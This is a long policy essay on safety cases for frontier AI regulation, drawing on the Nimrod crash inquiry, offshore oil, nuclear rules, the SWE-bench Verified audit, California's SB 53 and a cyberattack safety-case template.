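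Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary, which describes how each organisation failed. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

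In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore had their conclusion from the start. The ministry was also going through years of reorganisation and cuts, and its logistics branch had to reduce costs by 20 per cent in five years. In November 2004, part of the duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call.

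In the Nimrod case, signing a report without reading it was theatre, but BAE's deliberate silence was closer to deception, and the reports also contained ordinary factual mistakes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that BAE said nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, and that QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report.

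People have drawn different but compatible lessons from the crash. The MIT Energy Initiative document says the inquiry cited safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) stresses Haddon-Cave's finding that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss, and concludes that safety cases are crucial when people use them well. Preparing the safety case was the best chance to find the danger of having the pipe next to the fuel. That chance was missed, and the finished case gave everyone a reason to stop looking, though it did not create the danger.

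Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" but described a dozen common faults in military ones. Consultants wrote at great length to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some consultancies had their secretaries prepare the documents. Auditors mostly checked the process rather than the substance.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. One witness, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Another said that safety cases written by outside consultants were completely ineffective, because the people who ran the railway had not done the thinking.

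### Leveson's objection to arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees a problem in the task of writing a safety case, so more careful authors might not be a sufficient remedy for safety cases like the Nimrod's. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. Her main worry is that arguing that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae (2014) summarised another part of her view, which is that a regulator who reads such an argument may adopt its author's way of thinking when they ought to act as an adversary.

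Leveson (2014) preferred to require particular safety activities, and argued on the same list that someone who must follow a specified process cannot choose which information to show the regulator or ignore negative evidence. This would solve the problem of the ten tests. If the law named all ten and required every result, the developer could not report one pass and omit the other results.

But somebody still has to choose the ten tests, and that person may also overlook a danger. Choosing well would be hard for frontier AI, because several dangers have no valid tests. Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore safety regulator, argued in a 2011 reply to Leveson, revised in 2014, that detailed rules also rest on the claim that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is just as hard to prove.

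Peter Ladkin, another engineer on the list, asked why confirmation bias did not do more damage in civil aviation, where engineers who check designs on the regulator's behalf often work for the manufacturer. His question suggests that professional norms and well-tested standards can restrain the bias, though frontier AI has much less of either. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic, reporting in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of the bias.

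### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

Offshore oil is the main example on the other side. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Cullen also led the inquiry into this disaster, more than ten years before he heard the complaints about railway safety cases. He recommended that offshore operators write safety cases, and regulations in 1992 required them to.

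According to Wilkinson, Cullen concluded that detailed rules alone were not enough. Rule-makers would never have kept up with changes in technology, and their rules would have discouraged new ways of making platforms safer. The new system kept some detailed rules but made each operator responsible for showing how it controlled its own major hazards, and a regulator could challenge what the operator said. Wilkinson thinks the industry wanted safety cases because the shock of the disaster made everyone determined to prevent another. He does not accept that it wanted them because they were cheap or easy, since they gave operators much more responsibility than before.

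Leveson compared this approach unfavourably with the safety programme for American nuclear submarines, which relies on prescribed requirements. Wilkinson answered that one navy runs a small number of similar submarines, whereas many companies run offshore installations of very different designs. Frontier AI resembles the submarines in that only a few companies build the most capable systems. But those systems change within months, which makes outdated rules a worse problem than they were offshore.

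Wilkinson also disputed Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". He said that she gave no source and that the published North Sea figures did not support it. He had helped to run the British regime and develop the Australian one, so he was not neutral. The figures he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the British regime started, so they cannot show whether accidents fell when it was introduced.

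Even with better figures, major disasters are too rare for a meaningful comparison from one year to the next, and minor injuries, which are common enough to count, are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Companies also changed their technology and management after Piper Alpha, and Wilkinson concedes that nobody can easily separate the effect of safety cases from everything else.

The best study he could point to was a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the regulations improved how operators identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in a structured way until they wrote a safety case. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review is evidence that a legal duty can make companies do real work, but it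 largely reports the perceptions of people in and around the industry and does not show how many lives the work saved.

Wilkinson thinks Leveson's critique leaves out the regulator. In Britain and Australia, a well-paid and respected regulator challenges what operators write, which he regards as the main protection against confirmation bias. The Nimrod had no comparable regulator, because the ministry that needed the aircraft also accepted its safety case. But Britain's railways did have a regulator, and Cullen heard that their safety cases had become bureaucratic and that operators wrote them mainly to comply.

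### How little the studies can show

Supporters of safety cases have looked for better evidence. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined assurance cases, a broader category that also covers properties such as security. They identified seven claims that people make for the method, including that it is more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organises information better, clarifies who is responsible for what, and offers a practical way to show that a company took due care.

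They did not test those claims rigorously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, point out that the results came entirely from interviews and published literature, which contained very little systematic research. Other reports describe large, successful projects that used safety cases, but Habli and colleagues regard these reports as little more than detailed anecdotes. In a review across several industries, Sujan and colleagues (2016) also noted that studies had found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a tool of regulatory oversight.

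Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, where much of the modern method originated, so they had good reason to report stronger evidence if they knew of any. They conclude that the evidence that safety cases work is weak, but not that safety cases are useless. Evidence is hard to gather because experiments are expensive, companies rarely share their cases, and no manager will pay for two complete safety programmes on the same aircraft so that researchers can compare them. The same problems affect most ways of managing safety, so critics who prefer detailed rules have no decisive evidence either. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with rival methods and study how each changes what engineers do.

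They sketch one such comparison, between the software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes and the software that lets an unmanned aircraft taxi by itself. A clearer and more rigorous safety argument might make little difference to the brakes, which engineers already understand well, but reduce accidents with the taxiing system. This is a hypothesis, and they add that too much formality could make things worse by hiding doubts that are hard to express in symbols. If the hypothesis is correct, frontier AI is the kind of unfamiliar technology that has most to gain from explicit argument. They also suggest, though nobody appears to have tested it, that safety cases might work only when the people writing them expect a rigorous review. That possibility matters a great deal to any legislature considering a mandate.

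### Frontier AI and "paper safety"

Ibrahim Habli returned to the subject in 2026 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, written with Feakins and another colleague. The paper argues that writers on AI have borrowed the name and general idea of a safety case but left out much of the method. Early papers on AI safety cases justified the idea partly by its use in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that this justification fails if AI developers do not use those industries' techniques.

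Feakins and colleagues point to a published outline for a cyberattack safety case that supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack directly with evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough. Other researchers propose a separate safety case for the first stage of training, which Feakins and colleagues think would break up a process that reviewers need to see whole. They also object to the suggestion that arguments from a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems, because they think opaque and powerful systems may need a careful company even more.

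Feakins and colleagues praise the rigour of some of the tests and do not accuse AI researchers of wanting to produce empty documents. But they fear that a safety case with no record of decisions throughout development could become "paper safety", an exercise in confirming what the company already believes. They see a similar concern in the criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who doubted that companies could write adequate cases in time. Greenblatt had warned that safety cases could distort people's thinking, and wanted developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

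Part of this criticism assumes that established practice works, since departing from it would not otherwise be a fault. Habli's earlier paper undermines that assumption, and the evidence that the practice works is weak. AI developers could also defend safety cases on other grounds, for example that a written argument is easier to criticise than a page of test scores.

The complaint that safety cases are written too late is stronger. In 2021, Habli and colleagues dismissed some criticisms of safety cases for wrongly assuming that engineers write them only at the end of development. Five years later, Habli and his new co-authors found that much of the AI literature described something close to this practice. By the end of development, a company has spent the money, chosen the design and probably announced the product, so it has the strongest incentive to conclude that the system is safe. A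 team that starts its safety case during design can still change the training data or decide against a risky method.

Feakins and colleagues show what a continuous record might look like, using the example of a model that could help someone with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The developer first notes that its training data contains relevant information and that it cannot remove all of it. It then trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, records that this method is imperfect, and adds training that makes the model reason about safety rules before it answers. Finally, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as more flattery of users. A reviewer could see from this record who accepted which risk, and when.

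Records do not guarantee attention, though. The Nimrod safety case listed hazards too, and left 40 per cent of them open. Feakins and colleagues present their own example as a diagram that begins with the goal that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Haddon-Cave had warned that such diagrams can become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because they start from the answer. He endorsed the advice of York engineers John McDermid and Tim Kelly to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of that "the system is safe", and to state where more work is needed. Much of the diagram by Feakins and colleagues does concern controls, but its opening goal can still lead readers to look for evidence that supports it.

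### Whether a mandate causes the problem

Even without a law, companies can write safety cases for show. A developer might publish one to reassure customers or investors, or to persuade legislators not to regulate. Those readers usually know less than a regulator would and have no right to see the underlying data. A company acting voluntarily can also publish cases only for the models that look safe, which is the ten-test problem on a larger scale.

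The Nimrod's history also makes it hard to blame the law alone. BAE began work on the safety case in 2001, the year before the regulations came in, although the ministry may already have expected them. People assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and staff were under pressure from cuts and reorganisation.

Still, a mandate probably makes some parts of the problem worse. It brings in developers who have no interest in safety cases and will do the minimum. If the mandate requires approval, it also gives developers more reason to avoid an unfavourable conclusion, because one that admits to serious doubt may lose months of sales. And the public trusts a regulator's acceptance more than a company's own assurance, so a bad case can mislead more people.

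The type of duty therefore matters a great deal. Under a filing duty, admitting a gap does not block the release, so a developer has less reason to hide one, though it may still worry about its reputation or lawsuits. The regulator has not approved the case and can say so publicly if a developer implies otherwise. An approval duty puts developers under much more pressure to hide gaps, but it also lets the reviewer send back a poor case. Whether it leads to more cases written only to satisfy the rule than a filing duty does depends mostly on whether the reviewer uses that power.

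The effect of a mandate also depends on what the safety case replaces. Habli and colleagues use the term "safety energy" for the money and effort an organisation puts into safety. If a careful developer has to take its best engineers off testing to write 300 pages, the mandate has made its system less safe. A careless developer that would otherwise have written nothing loses little safety work, and even an empty safety case commits it to specific claims that a regulator or court can later compare with what happened.

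### What might keep the cases honest

QinetiQ was formally independent but signed the Nimrod case without reading the reports, so independence is not enough. Reviewers also need access to the raw evidence, time to examine it, and permission to reject the conclusion. They are more useful if they start with the substance of a few important claims than if they check that every section is present. A reviewer who is short of time could choose one claim that the developer did not expect anyone to question and trace it back to the original test records. Haddon-Cave cites a warning by Tim Kelly that organisations too often lack people with the skill to challenge a safety case, which is a different skill from writing one. In frontier AI, many of the people who can challenge a safety case work for the developers.

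Independent review comes after the developer has selected the evidence. A "risk case", a separate written case that the system is dangerous, addresses this selection directly because someone else must look for the evidence the first team neglected. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence officials reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

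The objection confuses a proposal to rename safety cases with a proposal to have a second team argue the opposite side. Haddon-Cave wanted a single document for each aircraft, called a risk case to remind its writers that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by Britain's Military Aviation Authority, lists the new name among the four of his 84 recommendations that the government rejected. The government accepted the other 80, at least in principle. Its rejection of the name is not evidence against using a second team.

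An opposing team has weaknesses too. If the developer chooses what data the team sees, the team will miss the same dangers the developer missed. If its members work for the developer, like the employee who writes the dissenting report under OpenAI's training guidelines, they may hesitate to embarrass their managers. Writing objections could also become as routine as writing safety cases once a team has done ten in a year. A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing and paying the opposing team itself and requiring the developer to answer the team's main points in writing. This would be expensive, but only a few systems a year would need it.

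Authors can also state their own doubts. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, propose separating the safety argument from a second argument about how much confidence the first one deserves. This would direct reviewers to the parts with the weakest support. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any technique for expressing this confidence as a number gives trustworthy results in ordinary use. A regulator would learn more from a plain statement such as "we ran four other tests, and the model failed two" than from such a number.

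Doubts stated in a safety case help only if someone reads them. The people who signed off the Nimrod safety case could apparently have discovered that some hazards had not been fully assessed by studying BAE's reports. Authors will also state fewer doubts if each one causes a delay, so a regulator that wants candour may have to treat an admitted gap more leniently than one it finds.

Penalties for misleading claims can support this distinction. A law that punishes developers for every safety claim that turns out to be false would also punish honest error and encourage vague writing. A law that punishes them for leaving out contrary evidence they already had would cover the kind of omission Haddon-Cave found at BAE. Neither law would do much about authors who never looked for such evidence, unless it also required them to look.

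The size of the penalty also matters. In the earlier example, delaying a release cost $2 billion at the lower estimate. If a misleading safety case avoids that delay and the regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering the omission, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion for honesty to be cheaper. Few legislatures would set a fine that high. Raising the chance of discovery to one in two would reduce the necessary fine to $4 billion. A regulator could do that by requiring developers to keep complete test records, inspecting them without warning and protecting employees who report omissions.

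## How a law can fix immature methods in place

Inspections and fines can push a developer to report its test results honestly, but they cannot make a poor test informative. If a law names that test, developers may have to keep using it for years after experts have found a better one. This is a form of lock-in, in which law, guidance or habit makes an early method hard to replace. The risk of lock-in is one of the better reasons to hesitate over an immediate mandate.

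American nuclear regulation provides a small example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a rule on emergency cooling that covers two named materials for cladding, the metal casing of fuel rods. These are zircaloy and ZIRLO, so a plant that wants to use another alloy, M5, needs an exemption. The NRC granted one to a plant in Arkansas in *Entergy Operations, Inc., Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1; Exemption* (2005), and was still granting them in 2024. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the Millstone plant in Connecticut applied in May 2023 and got its exemption in May 2024, although the NRC had long since approved the technical case for M5 and considered it an improvement on zircaloy.

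Plants could still use the better alloy under an exemption that left the safety criteria in force. But each plant had to request the exemption separately, and NRC staff had to explain again each time why an old rule need not apply.

### Where lock-in comes from

Statutory text is the hardest to change, because only the legislature can amend it. But an agency can also create the problem by itself. According to the notice about Millstone, no statute required the NRC to name particular cladding materials. The agency chose to name them, so it could have removed them.

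A regulator's guidance usually leaves developers free to take a different approach, but in practice they expect the regulator to accept their work with fewer questions if they follow it.

Technical standards spread a method further because legislators and regulators copy from them and from one another. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. As part of that review, the department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and adopt a federal definition where it fits the law's purposes. Matching definitions help companies that operate in several places, but they also make it harder for any one government to change a figure that several have adopted.

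Habit can also fix a method in place, though more slowly. A reviewer who has accepted ten safety cases with the same structure can get through the eleventh quickly, while an unfamiliar argument takes longer and exposes the reviewer to more blame if it proves wrong. Meanwhile, developers have hired staff, built software and signed contracts with outside testers to produce the evidence reviewers expect, which gives them a financial reason to defend the old method even if they disliked it at first.

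### Flexible safety cases and rigid guidance

Safety cases are supposed to avoid much of this lock-in. Buhl and colleagues list the risk of lock-in among the reasons to prefer safety cases to specific rules, because a developer writing a safety case can choose methods that suit its system and change them for the next one.

That freedom makes regulators harder to check. Safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a regulator is reviewing them properly. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases and explain individual decisions. Regulators may also publish the standard arguments they accept or prefer.

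This is sensible advice, but following it can bring back the rigidity that safety cases were meant to avoid. Suppose a regulator announces that it will normally accept an inability argument if a model fails five listed tests. The tests are optional, but in the earlier example, a delayed release cost the developer and its customers at least $2 billion. If a better but unfamiliar method raises the chance of such a delay by 5 percentage points, the expected cost of using it is at least $100 million, so most companies would run the five tests instead.

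The pressure is weaker under a filing duty, because an unusual argument cannot delay the release. It also depends on what the guidance specifies. European rail regulation permits three methods of showing that a system's risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues adapted them for AI, so that a developer could estimate the risk directly, compare its system with others, or show that it follows established guidelines. If guidance lists types of argument like these instead of specific tests, developers can use new tests without waiting for the regulator to revise it.

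### If a 2024 law had named a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly a respected test can fail. OpenAI published this set of 500 programming problems in August 2024 to correct an earlier benchmark, after experts reviewed 1,699 of the earlier problems and discarded the faulty ones. Each problem comes from a real bug in open-source software. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see.

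If a law passed late in 2024 had accepted a low score on SWE-bench Verified as evidence that a model lacked advanced coding ability, that choice would have been easy to defend. OpenAI recalls in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first and that its scores became standard in announcements of new models.

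The same paper, published on 23 February 2026, recommends abandoning it. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. It found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Most often, the hidden tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected repairs that worked. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

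The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen problems or answers during training. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could, for some tasks, reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

Contamination makes a model look more able than it is, which could burden a developer with safeguards it doesn't need. Unfair tests are the dangerous fault for an inability argument, because they make a model look less able than it is. Going by the audit, about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent. If the imaginary law had treated any score below 85 per cent as evidence of inability, that model would have counted as unable. In late 2024 that threshold might have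 looked cautious, because leading models were solving only about half the problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Under the imaginary law, developers would have had to keep running the old test until the legislature acted. A fast legislature would not have solved the problem either, because OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, about five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, including some with tests that an incomplete repair can pass. Over eight months, the leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

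How much harm the law would have done depends on how it used the score. If developers only had to report the score, they could have added that they no longer believed it, and the main loss would have been some wasted work. If a low score entitled them to release a model, the regulator would have had to accept evidence that the test's own publisher had disowned. A law that required a safety case but named no test would have avoided both results. However, a developer could still have cited the old benchmark, and a reviewer would have had to know about the audit to object.

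### California's threshold of 10^26

SB 53 names no benchmark, and staff of the California Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose about their handling of catastrophic risk. It does use a numerical threshold to decide whom it covers, defining a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

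The amount of computation is a proxy for the danger that legislators care about. Computation is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model yet to run capability tests on, and because it is harder to dispute than a test score.

The figure is older than SB 53. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the sketch by Buhl and colleagues both used it in 2024, and it has stayed the same through two years of rapid progress. It can go out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will exceed it with models that are no longer near the frontier. And as training methods improve, developers will get the same abilities from less computation. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would have needed only a quarter as many in 2026, and the law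 would not have covered it.

California's definition counts the computation a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot escape it by moving work from the first stage of training to a later one. But the definition leaves out the computation a model uses while answering and the software that helps it use tools, although both can make the model more capable.

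It is still hard to tell whether the 10^26 threshold remains a good one. It is probably still a reasonable way to identify companies that spend heavily on training, but each year it becomes a less reliable guide to which models are dangerous. This flaw is less serious than the one in the imaginary benchmark law, because a model below the threshold is only exempt from certain duties, and no official has declared it safe. Governor Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that smaller models might prove as dangerous, also applies to SB 53.

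The first official assessment is due by 1 January 2027. In it, the department must look for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. These criteria seem likely to favour keeping some measure of computation, because a measure of dangerous capability would do badly on all three.

### Fifty years of American nuclear rules

The cladding rule is one of many detailed requirements that American reactor operators have inherited. The NRC acknowledges that it based most of its requirements on limited experience, early in the history of reactor technology. According to the NRC's history, officials traditionally asked what could go wrong and what the consequences would be, but did not estimate how likely those failures were. They relied on engineering margins and several layers of protection, and required safety systems on the assumption that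 accidents would happen.

In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, its first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Lawrence (2026), of Idaho National Laboratory, calls the change that followed "a 50-year journey". In 1986, detailed studies of five working reactors revealed things the older analysis had missed, including how much of the risk came from external events and from failures with a common cause. The NRC formally endorsed wider use of these methods in 1995, but operators still had to obey each existing rule until the agency revised it. From 1998 to 2007 the NRC approved a series of narrow programmes, which Lawrence calls "piecemeal progress".

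The old rules became more awkward as new reactor designs appeared. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the rules mostly suited large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and that in 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework that could cover any technology. The NRC approved this framework, called Part 53, in March 2026. Under it, applicants propose their own measures of risk and show how their design protects the public, which is much closer to a safety case. But Part 53 is voluntary, and the two older sets of rules remain available, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

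More than half a century passed between the first systematic estimate of reactor risk and a general licensing route built around such estimates. People who want AI law to wait can fairly cite this delay as a warning, but supporters of a mandate can reply that reactors had binding safety requirements throughout, and that the NRC improved its methods without suspending those requirements. The history doesn't show what would have happened if the government had waited for the science.

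Schuett and colleagues recommend that AI regulation move from principles to rules. Nuclear regulation moved the other way, partly because regulators could not readily judge a plant by its overall risk until someone had worked out how to estimate it. Before then, specific precautions were more practical. An AI law that sets a ceiling on risk faces the same difficulty today.

However, some of the early nuclear rules were more likely than others to become outdated. A requirement for several independent layers of protection makes sense whether the chance of an accident is one in a thousand or one in a million, but a rule that specifies an alloy becomes an obstacle as soon as someone invents a better one. For frontier AI, a duty to run a named benchmark would probably become outdated in the same way, while a duty to protect a model against theft would probably remain useful.

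### Having no law can also persist

Methods can also become fixed without a law. No law required anyone to use SWE-bench Verified, yet it became a standard measure across the industry, and about eighteen months passed before its publisher advised everyone to stop using it. Companies also base early versions of their methods on those of other fields. Schuett and colleagues note that Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its framework on those that American health agencies use for laboratories handling dangerous organisms.

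Companies can still drop a voluntary norm more easily than a legal requirement. OpenAI could abandon the benchmark on the day it published the audit. But other companies were free to keep reporting it, and customers or investors who compare models by a familiar score can give them a reason to do so.

Critics of early legislation assume that legislators will be slow to repair an outdated rule, but the voluntary-first path needs the same legislators to act promptly once the methods are mature or a danger becomes clear. Legislators who are too slow to update a law may well be too slow to pass one when it is needed. A legislature might still respond quickly to a disaster while ignoring a technical definition for decades, but then the law would arrive after the disaster, and its drafters would choose its methods in a hurry.

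California offers some evidence that a gap in the law need not last, since SB 53 took effect about fifteen months after the veto of SB 1047. The two kinds of delay also do different damage. An outdated rule burdens every developer it covers, including careful ones, and may give false reassurance. Having no rule matters little while systems are harmless but could do great damage if one is not. Which delay is worse therefore depends on how soon dangerous systems are likely to arrive, and the debate about lock-in cannot settle that.

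### Ways to keep a law open to change

Legislators can reduce lock-in, but most ways of doing so leave developers less sure what the law will require when they finish a model.

| Remedy | How it limits lock-in | Cost in legal certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Someone must look at the method at fixed intervals | Low, because nothing changes until lawmakers act |
| Expiry date | The method lapses unless someone renews it | High near the date, when renewal is in doubt |
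| Delegated guidance | A regulator can change the method without a new statute | Moderate, depending on how much notice it gives |
| Duty framed as an outcome | The law names no method | High, because adequacy is a matter of judgement |
| Right to substitute | A developer may use another method if it serves the same purpose | Low for those who keep to the named method |

Under SB 53's review clause, the department recommends changes, but the Legislature has to adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. The final SB 53 gives companies more certainty than either arrangement and keeps elected legislators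 in control, but updates have to wait for the Legislature, the slowest step in the process.

Suppose the imaginary law in the benchmark example had a yearly review on 1 January. The January 2026 review would have come seven weeks before OpenAI published its audit, and reviewers might well have approved the test. The next review would have come in January 2027, after OpenAI had also rejected the successor, and the legislature would still have had to vote. A yearly review may suit a threshold for computation, but it is too slow for a named test unless new evidence can trigger an extra review.

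Reviews can also weaken a law. K&L Gates reports that a draft of Part 53 required reactor operators to keep the public's radiation doses from effluents as low as reasonably achievable, but that the final version dropped this requirement. The NRC, which the president had ordered to reconsider the principle, said its general radiation standards were sufficient. Whatever the merits of that change, advocates of frequent reviews should expect companies and politicians to use them for their own purposes.

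An expiry date works better on a test named in the law than on the whole law. If the whole law expires, opponents can end every duty by blocking a renewal vote. If only the test expires, developers must still show that their systems are safe and justify whatever other evidence they use. A regulator could require a fresh audit before renewing the test. OpenAI found that AI models now make such audits easier, though it still used five engineers to review each suspect task in SWE-bench Pro. A company that starts a long training run shortly before the expiry date would not know which test will count when the run ends. Letting it keep the old test would remove that uncertainty, but the old test may already have failed.

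Delegating the choice to a regulator avoids waiting for a legislative vote, but regulators can still leave old text in place. The NRC had the power to change the cladding rule but relied on exemptions instead. PolicyRisk's *Fuel Facelift for Catawba* (2026) reports that the agency granted another exemption in March 2026, for a different alloy.

Still, an AI law could borrow from the exemption procedure. An operator can avoid a rule by showing, among other things, that the change poses no undue risk and that applying the rule is not necessary to achieve its purpose. Developers could have a similar right to replace a named test with a better one. The procedure would have to be much faster, because Millstone waited more than a year and OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro after about five months. It would also have to put the burden of proof on the developer, or companies would use it to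 replace hard tests with easy ones.

An outcome duty lasts longest because it contains nothing that can go out of date. But Schuett and colleagues warn that broad principles can lead to biased or arbitrary decisions, and a developer may not learn that its evidence was inadequate until the regulator rejects it. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty without prescribing a method. In Part 53, for instance, the NRC specified that operators do not have to demonstrate continuously, in real time, that they meet their risk objectives. A frontier AI regulator could say when a safety case must be updated, how long a review will take, and that a developer who promptly reports a flaw in its own test will not be penalised for having relied on it.

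## Developers' influence over templates and standards

If a law sets an outcome but names no method, developers must still write a safety case, and most will look for a template to copy. A template lists the claims a case should make, how those claims connect and what evidence could support them. Whoever writes it decides which risks to include, where to set the capability thresholds, which evidence counts and how much confidence is enough. The companies that will use the template have an interest in all of these choices.

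### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a detailed example that November. Three of the seven authors were at the Centre for the Governance of AI and four at the British government's AI Safety Institute. None listed a developer as their employer. Their template sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks, and moves from a general claim to a specific one:

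1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Every cyberattack is either conventional, using known techniques, or novel. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer watches for them after release, promises to revise the case if one appears, and keeps an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.
3. Conventional attacks come down to a list of "risk models", each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. The developer tests at least the easiest ones, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
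4. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks and a score that would signal danger.
5. The system stays below that score, and the testers tried hard enough to bring out its full ability.

The worked example concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The system must not make this person as good at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of text hidden in a target system.

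Most steps in the argument also depend on a side-claim, for instance that the list of risk models is complete, that the exercises resemble real attacks, or that the score treated as dangerous is set at the right level. Developers exercise much of their discretion in these side-claims. Goemans and colleagues want most of them supported by experiments, expert opinion or outside validation, but leave a few as unsupported assumptions. They also list ways the argument could fail. For example, because the company wants to release the system, evaluators may pick tasks it does badly at.

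### How small changes reverse the verdict

Suppose that non-experts working alone solve 10 per cent of the exercises, apprentices 30 per cent, and practitioners with three to ten years' experience 60 per cent. Non-experts who use a new model solve 40 per cent. This is above the template's threshold, the apprentice level, so the inability argument fails. If the template had set the threshold at the practitioner level, the same model would have passed by 20 percentage points.

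A developer could get the same result without changing the template. Goemans and colleagues prefer to set the danger score by testing people, but they also accept expert estimates. If the experts estimate that an apprentice would solve 45 per cent of the exercises, the model passes, even though an experiment would have shown 30 per cent.

Leaving out a threat can have the same effect. Goemans and colleagues mention spear phishing, in which an attacker uses personal details to trick someone into revealing secrets, as one method a developer might consider, but their worked example covers only finding and exploiting software weaknesses. A model that is poor at capture-the-flag exercises but excellent at writing deceptive emails would pass a safety case that only copied the example. They say that their examples are not exhaustive, but a developer in a hurry could easily treat them as a full list.

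The template also focuses on whether AI makes attackers more skilled, so it can miss AI that only lets them attack more often. An attacker who launches 10 attacks a month, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, succeeds about once every ten months. If a model raises the number to 1,000 a month, the same attacker succeeds about ten times a month without becoming more skilled. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and recommend more research on it.

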